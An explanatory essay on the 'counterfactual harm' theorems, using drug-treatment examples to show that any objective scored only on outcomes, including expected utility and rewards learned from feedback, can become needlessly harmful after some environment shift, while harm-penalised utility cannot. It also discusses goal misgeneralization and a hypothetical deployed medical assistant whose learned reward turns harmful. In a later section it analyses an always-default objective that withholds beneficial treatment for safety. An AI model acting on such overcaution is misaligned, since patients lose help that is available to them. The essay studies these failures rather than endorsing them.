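# Whether a utility-maximising AI system can be made harmless under every shift in its environment

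## What the question asks and the concepts it needs

Many AI systems choose actions by scoring how good each possible outcome would be. The designer sets these scores or has the system learn them from feedback. The system then estimates how likely each action is to lead to each outcome, and takes the action with the highest average score. Such a system can behave well where its developers trained and tested it but do avoidable damage elsewhere, because the same actions lead to outcomes with different probabilities there. Researchers in AI safety and in causal inference (the study of what effects actions have) have asked whether a better way of scoring outcomes could prevent this in every environment. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) proved that, under mild conditions, every scoring method of this type permits needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment.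 The paper's example of two medical treatments illustrates what "needlessly harmful" means.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Half of the patients with a certain disease survive without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction that no one can foresee. The survival rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 under treatment 1 and also 0.8 under treatment 2.

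A clinical trial would therefore rank the treatments equal. Richens and colleagues say that doctors would still systematically prefer treatment 1, though they cite no survey. The reasoning is that everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died anyway, while treatment 2 kills some people who would have lived without treatment.

Survival rates can't show that difference, because it depends on what would have happened to the same person under another action. Richens and colleagues compute it with a structural causal model, in which a fixed rule determines each variable from its direct causes and a noise term that represents everything the model leaves unobserved. They keep the patient's noise terms the same, change the action, and recompute the outcome.

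In this example the noise consists of three independent facts about a patient:

- With probability 0.5 the patient is robust to the disease and recovers without treatment.
- With probability 0.4 the patient is resistant to treatment 1.
- With probability 0.2 the patient is allergic to treatment 2.

Untreated patients live if they are robust. Patients on treatment 1 live if they are robust or not resistant. Patients on treatment 2 live if they are not allergic. These rules determine whether each patient lives under each of the three options, and multiplying the probabilities gives the expected number of patients of each kind among 1,000.

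| Patients per 1,000 | Untreated | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | lives | lives | lives |
| 100 | lives | lives | dies |
| 240 | dies | lives | lives |
| 160 | dies | dies | lives |
| 60 | dies | lives | dies |
| 40 | dies | dies | dies |

Each row lists a patient's potential outcomes, meaning the outcomes that patient would have under each available action. The left-hand column gives their joint distribution, or how often each combination occurs. The outcome statistics include only the survival rate under each option (500, 800 and 800 per 1,000). A perfect randomised trial would reveal these rates and nothing more, because each patient receives only one treatment. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, face the same problem when they try to train systems that avoid harming individuals, because the data contain the outcome of the action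 taken and never the outcome of the alternative.

Both treatments leave 200 people dead. Under treatment 1, the dead are the 160 and the 40, all of whom the disease would have killed anyway. Under treatment 2, they are the 100, the 60 and the 40, and the 100 would have survived without treatment.

### Scoring outcomes and measuring harm

Write a for the action, x for the context (whatever the system knows beforehand, such as a patient's medical history) and y for the outcome. A factual objective is a score J(a, x, y) that depends on these three things only. A system that pursues it picks the action with the highest expected score,

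E[J | a, x] = Σ P(y | a, x) · J(a, x, y),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. The outcome statistics P(y | a, x) are all the system has to know about the world to do this. Expected utility is the standard case, with J replaced by a utility function U that expresses the preferences of the person affected. Cost functions and the cumulative reward of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on a reward signal) are factual objectives too. If a patient cares only about survival, so that U is 1 for life and 0 for death, the expected utilities are 0.5 without treatment and 0.8 for either drug, and a system that maximises expected utility has no reason to prefer one drug to the other.

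A factual objective can be less crude than that. Because J may depend on the action, a designer who already knows about the allergy could score deaths after treatment 2 lower than deaths after treatment 1, which correctly breaks the tie in favour of treatment 1. But the designer has chosen this adjustment to suit one population, and the theorem of Richens and colleagues addresses whether any such adjustment keeps working elsewhere.

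Their measure of harm brings in the missing comparison. It needs a default action, written ā, as a baseline; here that is giving no treatment. Writing Y(ā) for the outcome the same person would have had under the default action, the counterfactual harm of action a, once the outcome y has occurred, is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)},

with the sum over the outcomes y′ that the default action might have produced. The first factor is the probability, given what happened, that the default action would have led to y′. The second is the utility the person lost by not getting y′, and it is zero if y′ would have been no better. Cutting off at zero matters. Without it, gains to some patients would cancel losses to others and the formula would collapse into a difference of averages.

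A patient who dies after treatment 2 must have been allergic. Since allergy and robustness are independent, there is a 0.5 chance that this patient would have survived untreated, so the harm is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Before anyone takes the drug, the chance of such a death is 0.2, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, or the 100 patients per 1,000 in the table. A patient who dies after treatment 1 was not robust and would have died regardless, so the harm of treatment 1 is 0.

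Richens and colleagues define benefit, the counterpart of harm, as the expected gain of those whom the action leaves better off. They prove that an action's expected utility exceeds that of the default action by its benefit minus its harm. For example, Treatment 1 saves 300 people per 1,000 and harms none, while Treatment 2 saves 400 and kills 100. Both save a net 300 lives, so expected utility does not distinguish between them. A maximiser of expected utility will always accept one more unit of harm in return for one more unit of benefit.

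The formula quantifies an older idea from philosophy, the counterfactual comparative account of harm. In Hanna's version, from *Harm* (2015), an event is overall harmful for someone if and only if they would have been better off had it not occurred. Accounts of this kind are dominant, as their critic Adam Wingårdh grants in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026). Their rivals include the definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), which uses a default level of utility instead of a default action.

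### Choosing the default action

The formula does not specify the default action. Richens and colleagues leave that choice to whoever asks the question, just as someone who measures a treatment effect has to choose whether to compare the treatment with a placebo or with another drug. Their examples show that the choice can greatly change the measured harm. If guidelines require treatment 1 and a doctor neglects to treat the patient at all, the natural default is treatment 1, and the neglect has an expected harm of 0.3 (the 240 and the 60 in the table). If a passer-by with no duty of care also does nothing, the natural default is doing nothing. The passer-by's harm is then zero, because the action is compared with itself. A harm of zero does not imply moral approval, and Richens and colleagues allow that the failure to help may be reprehensible.

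Changing the baseline can reverse the ranking of the two drugs. If treatment 2 is the default, for example because it is the established standard of care, then treatment 2 has no harm and treatment 1 has a harm of 0.16, for the 160 people per 1,000 whom treatment 2 would have saved. Any claim that a system is harmless is therefore relative to a chosen baseline.

### What "harmless" means here

Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if some other available action has at least the same expected utility and less expected counterfactual harm. With no treatment as the default, treatment 2 is strictly harmful because treatment 1 saves as many people and harms fewer. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each context, and an objective is strictly harmful in a given environment if at least one policy that maximises it there sometimes takes a strictly harmful action. Expected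 utility is strictly harmful in the example because the two treatments have the same expected utility, so a system that maximises it could choose either one.

So "harmless" means free of needless harm, which is a much weaker requirement than harming nobody. Suppose treatment 1 goes off the market, leaving a choice between treatment 2, with 80% survival and a harm of 0.1, and no treatment, with 50% survival and no harm. Treatment 2 is no longer strictly harmful, because the only alternative has lower expected utility. For every 1,000 patients treated, it still kills 100 who would otherwise have lived. Richens and colleagues accept that it may still be the morally preferable choice.

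The definition also permits harm that could be avoided with only a small loss in total outcome. Li and colleagues construct four patients who each face a choice between surgery and medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the best total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases it leaves patients worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and reduces that rate to a quarter. Most people would probably choose the second plan, but double surgery is not strictly harmful because no alternative reaches 30.

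A weak standard of harmlessness makes an impossibility theorem stronger, because a system that cannot be relied on to avoid harm that gains it nothing will also fail a stricter standard with the same baseline. But a weak standard is a disadvantage in a guarantee of safety, because a system could meet it in every environment and still do a lot of damage for small gains.

### What kind of change

Distribution shift is the general term in machine learning for a difference between the data a system trained on and the data it receives later. In one common kind, which Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) call individual selection bias in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, only the mix of inputs changes, and the relation between input and outcome stays the same. For example, a hospital might start to admit more elderly patients, while elderly patients respond to the drugs as they did before.

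The theorem concerns outcome shifts, which are changes in how actions produce outcomes. In a structural causal model, the rule that computes the outcome can change, the distribution of its noise term can change, or both can. For example, if the allergy to treatment 2 becomes twice as common, the noise distribution changes, survival under treatment 2 drops to 60%, and the treatment's harm rises to 0.2. A new trial would show the drop in survival.

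No trial can detect some outcome shifts. Suppose half of the patients are still robust and a fifth are still allergic, but the allergy occurs only in people who are not robust. Treatment 2 still saves 80%, and its harm falls from 0.1 to 0, because everyone it kills would have died anyway. If the allergy instead occurs only in robust people, survival is still 80%, but the harm rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The outcome statistics are identical in all three populations, so any factual objective gives treatment 2 the same expected score in each.

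### Relearning the statistics or carrying the old policy over

"Harmless under every shift" can mean two quite different things, depending on what the system does once the environment has changed.

In the relearning version, the system learns the new outcome statistics and keeps its objective. Richens and colleagues have this version in mind when they say that a system should at the very least be able to retrain in the new environment without anyone adjusting its objective. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a map from shifts to policies, and calls it robustly capable if its policy is optimal under every shift. In one of the paper's examples, a weather-reporting system learns that the wind gauge at its station has jammed and always shows "no wind". If its score depends on the true weather, a robustly capable system stops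 repeating the reading and estimates the wind from its other instruments. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) uses a graded standard, under which a system adapts to a shift if it finds a policy with low regret. Regret is the shortfall of the policy's expected utility from the best achievable in that environment. This paper also holds the utility function fixed. If the system relearns perfectly, its regret is zero everywhere, and any needless harm that remains comes from the objective.

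In the carry-over version, the developers move a trained system to a new environment and it does not relearn anything. A variant of the drug example shows how this differs from relearning. If only 10% of patients are allergic during training, treatment 2 saves 90% and treatment 1 saves 80%, so a maximiser of expected utility gives everyone treatment 2. That policy is not strictly harmful, because no other policy saves as many patients. If the allergy rate then rises to 30%, treatment 2 saves only 70% and becomes strictly harmful, with a harm of 0.15. A system that relearns the statistics switches to treatment 1, while one with a carried-over policy keeps prescribing treatment 2. But at an allergy rate of exactly 20%, relearning no longer helps, because the two drugs tie again and have the same expected utility.

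Developers may also carry over a model of the world or a learned goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes an imagined medical AI that has learned the precise effects of two treatments and then meets patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. The paper gives two possible internal models for the system, which match on everything it could have observed in training but differ on which treatment is better for the new patients. Someone who had watched the system only in its old setting therefore could not tell which treatment it would choose.

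*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) showed that a system can learn to pursue an unintended goal competently even when its designers specified the right one, because both goals led to good performance in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a mouse in a maze whose cheese is usually in the top-left corner during training. A mouse that has learned to head for the corner does almost as well in training as one that has learned to find the cheese, but it goes to the wrong place when the cheese is elsewhere. Only the frequency of each layout has changed, not the rules of the maze, so this is not an outcome shift. A mouse with an optimal route for every layout would still act optimally after the change, so a goal carried over from training can fail under milder changes than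 the theorem of Richens and colleagues requires.

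## The proof that every objective over outcomes can turn harmful

The mouse in the maze would find its cheese if it could retrain on the new layouts. But Richens and colleagues proved two theorems about needless harm that retraining can't remove. In both theorems, the system relearns the outcome statistics perfectly after an outcome shift and keeps the same objective.

### The two theorems and their conditions

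Theorem 3 concerns a system that maximises the expected utility of the person it acts for. If that person's utility is outcome dependent (a condition explained below) for the default action and one other action, some outcome shift makes expected utility a strictly harmful objective.

Theorem 4 shows that if utility is outcome dependent for the default action and two other actions, then for every factual objective J there is an outcome shift that makes J strictly harmful. For both theorems, the condition needs to hold in only one context. Both also assume that no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome, so bad data are not the reason for the failure.

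Outcome dependence means that the utility ranges of the actions overlap. Every pair of different actions aᵢ and aⱼ in the set must satisfy

max U(aᵢ, x, y) > min U(aⱼ, x, y),

with the maximum and minimum taken over the outcomes y. In words, the best result of either action beats the worst result of the other. Suppose a drug's side effects cost a patient 0.1 whether or not the drug works. Utility is then 1 or 0 without the drug, and 0.9 or −0.1 with it. These ranges overlap, because living with side effects beats dying untreated, and living untreated beats dying with side effects. The condition fails for a patient who would rather die treated than live untreated. Treatment is right for such a patient at any survival rate, so the system has nothing to learn from data. Richens and colleagues point out that tasks which call for learning typically meet the condition.

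The theorems need different numbers of actions because the default action has zero harm in every environment. If there is only one alternative, a designer who is free to choose J can add a tiny fixed bonus for the default action, which would settle every tie in expected utility in favour of the harmless option. Theorem 3 rules out this bonus because its system maximises the person's utility unmodified. Theorem 4 allows any J, so its proof needs two actions whose harm can change, with no fixed preference between them that is safe in every environment.

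### One table, many amounts of harm

In this example, a treatment raises survival from 50% to 80%, and the default action is no treatment. Every patient belongs in one of four cells, and the table gives the share of patients in each. The number φ is adjustable.

| | Lives if treated | Dies if treated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives if untreated | 0.4 − φ | 0.1 + φ | 0.5 |
| Dies if untreated | 0.4 + φ | 0.1 − φ | 0.5 |
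| Total | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, call the patients in the upper row "always survivors" and "harmed", and those in the lower row "responders" and "never survivors". A trial measures the totals but not φ. The treatment's harm is the share of harmed patients, 0.1 + φ.

Raising φ from 0 to 0.05 in a population of 1,000 turns 50 always survivors into harmed patients and 50 never survivors into responders. As before, 500 people live if no one is treated and 800 live if everyone is. But treating everyone now kills 150 people who would have lived without treatment, up from 100.

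No cell can fall below zero, so φ can range from −0.1 to 0.1 and the harm from 0 to 0.2. Treatment 1 from the opening example has φ = −0.1 and treatment 2 has φ = 0. If the allergy occurred only in robust people, φ would be 0.1. (Other survival rates give other ranges, for which statisticians have general bounds.)

Causal theorists place this gap in a hierarchy with three levels: what one observes, what happens under each intervention, and what would have happened to the same individual under another action. The higher levels determine the lower ones, and *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes each step down as a kind of projection. A projection can lose information, so different joint distributions of potential outcomes can produce the same outcome statistics.

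The full proof has to work for any utility function, not only for survival. Richens and colleagues start by building a convenient environment. For each action, they put all the probability on two outcomes, the best and the worst that the action can bring. They also make the potential outcomes independent of each other, as if each patient carried one sealed envelope per action, with a separately drawn result in each. They show that a model of this kind can reproduce any outcome statistics. Then they move φ between the cells for one action and the default action, and leave the harm of every other action as it was. The harm of the chosen action changes by φ times

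L(best, worst) + L(worst, best) − L(best, best) − L(worst, worst).

Here L(r, s) is the utility a person loses if the default action would have brought its result r and the chosen action brings its result s, or zero if the person loses nothing. For survival, L(best, worst) is 1 and the other terms are 0, so the harm changes by exactly φ. For other utility functions, overlapping ranges make L(worst, best) zero, and the sum is positive as long as the utility of both actions varies with the outcome. The printed proof has the opposite sign for φ and the wrong sign for this factor. The correction only swaps the labels of the more harmful and less harmful environments.

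Theorem 4 requires utility under the default action to depend on what happens, but neither its wording nor the definition of outcome dependence includes this condition. Suppose the default action is a savings account that pays a fixed sum. A customer's loss is then the shortfall below that sum, so anyone can calculate it from the outcome alone. A factual objective that penalises the shortfall would avoid strict harm in every environment.

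### Why maximising utility fails

The proof of Theorem 3 is now short. Because the utility ranges overlap, a shift can set the outcome probabilities so that the default action and the alternative have the same expected utility, with both results still uncertain. The default action causes no harm, but the alternative causes some because a few people have a good result in the envelope for the default action and a bad one in the envelope for the alternative. The alternative is therefore strictly harmful, yet a maximiser of expected utility is indifferent between the two.

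In the drug example, this happens if the share of patients allergic to treatment 2 rises to 50%. Half of the treated patients then survive, the same share as would recover untreated. For every 1,000 people, the treatment saves 250 who would have died and kills 250 who would have lived. A system that maximises survival has no reason to prefer withholding it.

### Swapping the two treatments

Theorem 4 shows that maximising any factual score can turn harmful, so a designer cannot solve the problem by replacing plain survival with a more careful factual score. The two treatments in the opening example provide the shortest case.

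Swap the causal mechanisms of the two drugs, so that patients can be allergic to treatment 1 and resistant to treatment 2.

| | Survival, treatment 1 | Survival, treatment 2 | Harm, treatment 1 | Harm, treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original world | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Swapped world | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |

Under any factual objective, the expected score of treatment a is

0.8 × J(a, lives) + 0.2 × J(a, dies)

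in both worlds. The treatment that scores higher in one world therefore also scores higher in the other. Consider a system that must give one of the two. If its objective favours treatment 2, it is strictly harmful in the original world. If its objective favours treatment 1, it is strictly harmful in the swapped world. An objective that scores them equal counts as strictly harmful in both, because one of its optimal policies is, even if the system happens to choose the safer drug.

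Retraining the system does not change its policy, because trial data from the swapped world look just like the old data and the system learns the same statistics from them.

A designer who knows about the allergy to treatment 2 might score a death after that treatment as −1 instead of 0. Treatment 2 then scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and treatment 1 scores 0.8, so the system gives treatment 1, which is right in the original world. The system still gives treatment 1 in the swapped world, where out of every 1,000 patients it kills 100 who would have lived untreated.

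This penalty can do damage even when one drug saves more people than the other. Suppose in the swapped world only 30% of patients are resistant to treatment 2, so it saves 85% and harms nobody. Its score is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7, still below treatment 1's 0.8. The system therefore keeps giving treatment 1, even though it saves fewer people and is the only drug that kills patients who would have recovered.

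Recording causes of death and penalising only deaths from an allergic reaction would work for the swap, since the reactions would now appear under treatment 1, but it fails under a different shift. In this shift, the allergy to treatment 2 occurs only in people whom the disease would have killed anyway. Treatment 1 weakens the defences of some robust patients, 20% of the population, who then die of the disease, and it cures everyone else. As in the original world, 20% of patients die of the disease under treatment 1 and 20% die of allergic reactions under treatment 2, so the recorded causes of death are the same. Yet treatment 1 now has a harm of 0.2 and treatment 2 has none. However detailed the outcome y is, it never includes what would have happened to the same patient under another action.

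Better information about patients is similarly limited. A reliable allergy test would help in the original world, because doctors could give treatment 2 only to people who tolerate it. But the theorem applies within a single context, such as patients with the same test results, and a shift can introduce a new factor that the test does not measure.

### When the actions start with unequal harm

The swap works because patients care only about survival and both drugs have the same survival rate. In general, people may also care about the action itself, so the general proof can't simply swap two actions. Instead, it uses outcome probabilities that give the default action and both alternatives the same expected utility, and compares the harm of the alternatives.

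If the two alternatives are equally harmful, moving φ completes the proof. Moving it one way makes the first alternative more harmful than the second, and moving it the other way makes the first less harmful than the second. The outcome statistics don't change, so J ranks the alternatives in the same order both times and is wrong in at least one case.

If the alternatives start with unequal harm, changing φ may not reverse their order. Suppose half of all patients survive untreated. Drug A also saves half. Drug B saves three quarters, but death under drug B is so painful that its utility is −1 instead of 0. Expected utility is 0.5 in each case, since drug B gives 0.75 − 0.25. With independent outcomes, drug A has a harm of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Drug B has a harm of 0.375:

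- 12.5% of patients die under drug B but would have lived untreated, and they lose 2 each, which adds 0.25.
- Another 12.5% die under drug B and would have died anyway, but less painfully. They lose 1 each, which adds 0.125.

Depending on φ, drug B's harm ranges from 0.25 to 0.5, but it is never less than drug A's. An objective that prefers drug A would pass this test.

Richens and colleagues solve the problem with a mixed action, in effect a lottery that gives drug B with probability 2/3 and no treatment otherwise. Both options have an expected utility of 0.5, so the lottery does too. Giving no treatment causes no harm, so the lottery's harm is two thirds of drug B's, or 0.25, the same as drug A's. Changing φ can now move the lottery's harm above or below drug A's. The lottery's harm is 1/3 at one extreme and 1/6 at the other, while drug A's stays at 0.25. A factual objective ranks drug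 A and the lottery in the same order at both extremes, so it is strictly harmful at one of them. The same method works for any two alternatives with unequal harm, if the lottery includes the more harmful one with the right probability.

For this step, the proof restricts the system's options to drug A and the lottery. Some such limit is necessary, because an objective that always ranks the default action first would never be strictly harmful if the default were available.

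### Every rule that sees only outcome statistics

Theorem 4 is formally about objectives that are the expected value of some score J(a, x, y), but its argument applies more widely. The original and swapped worlds have the same outcome statistics, so any rule that depends on the world only through those statistics must treat the two drugs the same way in both.

Variance penalties are a common example. A cautious investor may maximise the expected return minus β times the variance of the return, where β sets the strength of the caution. Variance depends on the square of the mean, so it is not the expected value of any fixed score, but the outcome statistics determine it completely. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, each drug has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in both worlds, so the penalty is the same for both drugs and doesn't distinguish them. Rules based on the median outcome or the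 worst 5% of outcomes don't distinguish them either.

Statisticians call factual objectives standard losses, with the sign reversed because a loss measures what is bad. Koch and Imai note that the A/B test, which compares average outcomes under two options, is a special case. They cite Mueller and Pearl's example of a treatment that is safe for women and harmful for men but has the same average effect on both, so an A/B test would miss the difference.

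Some objectives that take unchosen actions into account also fail. Koch and Imai describe a judge who can release an arrestee, order supervision, or detain the person until trial. The judge's loss might include a penalty for detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released. That penalty depends only on the potential outcome under release, so its average can be calculated from the outcome statistics. Losses that are sums of such terms are called additive, and with three or more options they can lead to decisions that no standard loss would. But the average of an additive loss is the same in the original and the swapped drug world, so it ranks the two treatments in the same order in both.

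A penalty for releasing someone who then commits a crime they would not have committed under supervision is different because it depends on two potential outcomes of the same person, as counterfactual harm does. The outcome statistics do not determine its average. The swap does not work on harm-penalised utility because computing it requires knowledge of the causal model, not just the outcome statistics.

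An objective learned from human feedback can also turn harmful, even though people care about harm and may know things that outcome data do not contain. Richens and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that manages a woman's medical treatment, tests and lifestyle. It learns from feedback from her and her clinicians, who penalise harmful decisions by comparing them with standard treatment rules. The assistant appears safe, and its developers deploy it widely. But training has turned the feedback into a reward for combinations of actions and health outcomes, which is a factual objective. By Theorem 4, some shift makes that objective strictly harmful, even if the assistant retrains fully afterwards.

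The theorem assumes that the reward stays the same after the shift. If clinicians keep giving feedback and the developers update the reward, the objective changes too. Whether this helps depends on what the clinicians know. If they learn from laboratory work that treatment 1 now causes the allergic reactions, they can start to penalise it. If they have only survival rates, they cannot tell the two worlds apart either, and their feedback will favour the same drug in both.

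Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer also can't infer from behaviour alone how harmful an AI system believes its own actions are. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for new patients who take a blood-pressure drug. Before any observation, the difference in expected utility that the system sees between the treatments could be anything from −1 to 1. Complete knowledge of its behaviour in the old setting narrows this range to between −0.4 and 0.8, so the system could still prefer either treatment.

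### How likely and how large the shift is

Richens and colleagues write that systems with factual objectives are "guaranteed to pursue harmful policies" after certain shifts. The guarantee holds only if such a shift occurs. The theorems prove that one exists for each objective but don't give its probability.

What a designer should do depends heavily on the probability of the swapped world. If the original and swapped worlds were equally likely, each drug would have an expected harm of 0.05, and no factual objective could do better. If biologists had good reason to put the chance of the swapped world at one in a thousand, an objective that favours treatment 1 would have an expected harm of 0.0001. That objective would still fail the theorem's test, which requires safety in every environment.

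The theorems do not limit the size of the shift either. The swap exchanges the biological effects of two drugs, and the general construction confines each action to its best and worst outcomes, which may be very far from anything the system met in training. Smaller changes are often harmless. Suppose treatment 1 saves 80% of patients and treatment 2 saves 60%. A system that maximises survival gives treatment 1. Because no other option saves as many people, that choice can become strictly harmful only if the survival rates change enough for another option to save at least as many.

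Any amount of harm makes an action strictly harmful, whether it is one needless death per million patients or one per ten.

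## Ways around the proof and what they cost in helpfulness

An objective that always ranks the default action first is a counterexample to Theorem 4 as literally stated. For example, it could score the default action 1 and every other action 0. This score depends only on the action, so the objective is factual. The default action has zero harm in every environment, so a system that always takes it is never strictly harmful.

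### Safety through inaction

The proof of Theorem 4 excludes this objective by limiting the system's options to the two alternatives, or to one alternative and a lottery that includes the other, so the system can't take the default action.

The always-default objective also fails under those limits. It assigns 0 to either drug in the opening example, so a system that must give one of them is indifferent between them, even though one is strictly harmful. It also ranks the lottery between drug B and no treatment above drug A, because the lottery gives no treatment a third of the time. But a shift can make that lottery more harmful than drug A.

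Theorem 4 holds for systems that can't fall back on the default action. A doctor whose hospital requires one of two drugs is in that position, unlike a trading program that can leave a portfolio alone.

A system that always chooses the default saves 30 fewer patients per 100 than it could, in both the original and the swapped world. It withholds treatment 1 even in the original world, where that drug harms nobody.

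If there are two drugs and patients care only about survival, no less extreme factual objective is safe under every shift. Suppose one sometimes ranks a drug at least as high as no treatment, for example when the drug saves 80% of patients and half survive untreated. If the second drug also saves 80%, the first still scores at least as high as no treatment, because the factual score of an action depends only on that action's own statistics. One of the two drugs must therefore rank highest. A shift can make that drug kill people who would have lived and make the other drug harmless, in which case the objective is strictly harmful.

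The argument works for any survival rates strictly between 0 and 100%. If both drugs save fewer people than no treatment does, choosing either one is strictly harmful, because leaving patients untreated would save more people and harm nobody. Only objectives that never choose a drug pass the test, however good the drugs are. For a disease that kills 99% of untreated patients, a system with such an objective would reject two drugs that each save 99%, and 98 fewer patients in every 100 would survive.

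With a single drug, safety requires giving up much less helpfulness. A system with a tiny fixed bonus for the default action still gives the drug whenever doing so would save noticeably more people.

### Exact ties and near ties

A system that maximises the person's own utility, as in Theorem 3, can make a strictly harmful choice only when actions tie for the highest expected utility. A choice is strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and causes less harm. No action has more expected utility than the one the system chose, so the less harmful action must have exactly the same amount. Two drugs that each save 80% of patients would tie, but not if one of them saved 80.01%. If survival rates can take any value, exact ties are extremely rare.

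Theorem 3 is therefore a mild result for a system with perfect statistics, but real estimates are less precise. If a trial gives each of two drugs to 1,000 patients and both save about 80%, the standard error of the difference in survival is about 1.8 percentage points, so a system could easily mistake a slightly worse drug for the better one. If that drug is also more harmful, choosing it is strictly harmful even though the two drugs are not exactly tied.

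An objective that differs from the person's utility can fail across a range of environments, even with perfect statistics. Take the designer who scores a death after treatment 2 as −1. If treatment 2 has a survival rate of p in the swapped world, its expected score is 2p − 1, which stays below treatment 1's 0.8 until p reaches 90%. The system therefore wrongly chooses treatment 1 when p is between 80% and 90%. At 89%, this leads to 90 more deaths per 1,000 patients.

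The same thing happens with any factual objective that strictly prefers one of two actions that are equally good for people. Expected scores change gradually as the outcome probabilities change, so the other action can become slightly better for people while the objective still scores it lower. Over that range of probabilities, the system picks the action that is worse on average, and a shift can make it more harmful as well.

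The width of the region depends on the margin. If the designer scores a death after treatment 2 as −0.01 instead of −1, the region shrinks to between 80% and about 80.2%. The system then never gives up more than 2 lives per 1,000 patients, although treatment 1 still kills 100 who would have recovered untreated. A designer who suspects that one drug is more harmful can therefore act on this suspicion with little loss in total survival, but can't ensure that the suspicion is correct in every environment.

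When treatments don't tie on survival, a system that maximises survival avoids strict harm but can still cause a lot of harm. Suppose treatment 1 saves 79.9% of patients and harms nobody. Treatment 2 saves 80%, but causes a fatal allergic reaction in 20% of patients, all of whom would have recovered untreated, so its harm is 0.2. The system gives treatment 2 because one more patient in every 1,000 survives, even though the drug kills 200 who would have lived without it. Treatment 2 is not strictly harmful, because treatment 1 saves fewer people.

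### Why benefits cancel harms

The system makes this trade because expected utility registers only the difference between benefit and harm. Richens and colleagues state this as Theorem 1:

E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x] = E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x],

where b is the benefit of the action and h is its harm.

To prove this, let d be one person's utility under action a minus their utility under the default action. The person's benefit is max{0, d} and their harm is max{0, −d}. At least one of these is zero, so benefit minus harm always equals d. Average benefit minus average harm is therefore the average utility under a minus the average utility under the default, which doesn't depend on how the two outcomes are paired within each person.

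In the example above, treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.5 and a harm of 0.2, and treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.299 and no harm. A maximiser of expected utility compares only benefit minus harm, which is 0.3 for treatment 2 and 0.299 for treatment 1.

### Giving harm extra weight

Richens and colleagues' remedy is harm-penalised utility,

V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ · h(a, x, y),

where λ is the system's harm aversion. Its expected value is E[U | a, x] − λ · E[h | a, x]. By Theorem 1, this equals the expected utility of the default action plus

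E[b | a, x] − (1 + λ) · E[h | a, x].

The system therefore accepts one more unit of harm only in return for at least 1 + λ more units of benefit. With λ = 0, it maximises plain expected utility. With λ = 1, it accepts a drug that kills one more person only if the drug saves at least two more. In the example with 79.9% and 80% survival, any λ above 0.005 makes the system choose the harmless drug.

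Theorem 2 says that harm-penalised utility is never a strictly harmful objective if λ is positive. To prove it, let a be an action that maximises expected harm-penalised utility, and suppose it were strictly harmful. Some other action a′ would then have at least the same expected utility and less expected harm. Subtracting λ times the harm from each gives

E[U | a′, x] − λ · E[h | a′, x] > E[U | a, x] − λ · E[h | a, x].

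So a′ would have the higher expected harm-penalised utility, which contradicts the choice of a. The printed proof by Richens and colleagues has a plus sign before λ in this inequality. The step does not follow with a plus sign, because less harm would then lower the total, but the theorem is correct.

Nothing in the proof depends on the environment, so no outcome shift can break the guarantee. Nor does the default action have to be available. The two drug worlds show how the objective adapts:

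| | Expected score, treatment 1 | Expected score, treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original world | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.1λ |
| Swapped world | 0.8 − 0.1λ | 0.8 |

Any positive λ selects the harmless drug in both worlds, and no factual objective can do that.

The guarantee can also be very cheap. Write a\* for the action with the highest expected utility and a for the one the system chooses. Since a has at least as high a harm-penalised score as a\*, rearranging gives

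E[U | a\*, x] − E[U | a, x] ≤ λ · (E[h | a\*, x] − E[h | a, x]).

The loss in expected utility is at most λ times the harm avoided. With λ = 0.01, a system that reduces harm by 0.2 loses at most 2 survivors per 1,000 patients. A designer could instead have the system maximise expected utility first and use harm only to break exact ties. Such a system would never be strictly harmful and would lose no expected utility.

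But a very small weight λ protects people only when two actions are almost equally good. Otherwise, the system behaves like an ordinary maximiser of expected utility. Stronger protection needs a larger λ, which starts to make the system less helpful.

### What larger weights cost

If treatment 1 is taken off the market, a system in the original world chooses between treatment 2, which scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, and no treatment, which scores 0.5. It gives the drug as long as λ is below 3. For every 1,000 patients, the drug kills 100 who would have lived without it but saves 400 who would have died, so a system with λ = 1 still gives it. With λ = 4, the system withholds the drug and harms nobody, but 300 more people die. As λ grows, the system behaves more like the always-default objective, except where it can find a helpful action that harms no one.

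Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, reach the same trade-off from a different starting point. They let a decision maker assign one weight to saving a patient and another to killing one. If treatment itself costs nothing, their best policy treats a group of patients when

gain in survival rate ≥ λ × share of patients harmed,

where λ is the ratio of the second weight to the first, minus 1. This is the rule that harm-penalised utility gives with no treatment as the default. A heavier weight on harm raises the threshold for treatment and, as they put it, biases the policy towards inaction. They also allow the opposite preference. Someone who thinks that failing to save a patient is worse than killing one has a negative λ, and treats even some groups in which the drug lowers the survival rate.

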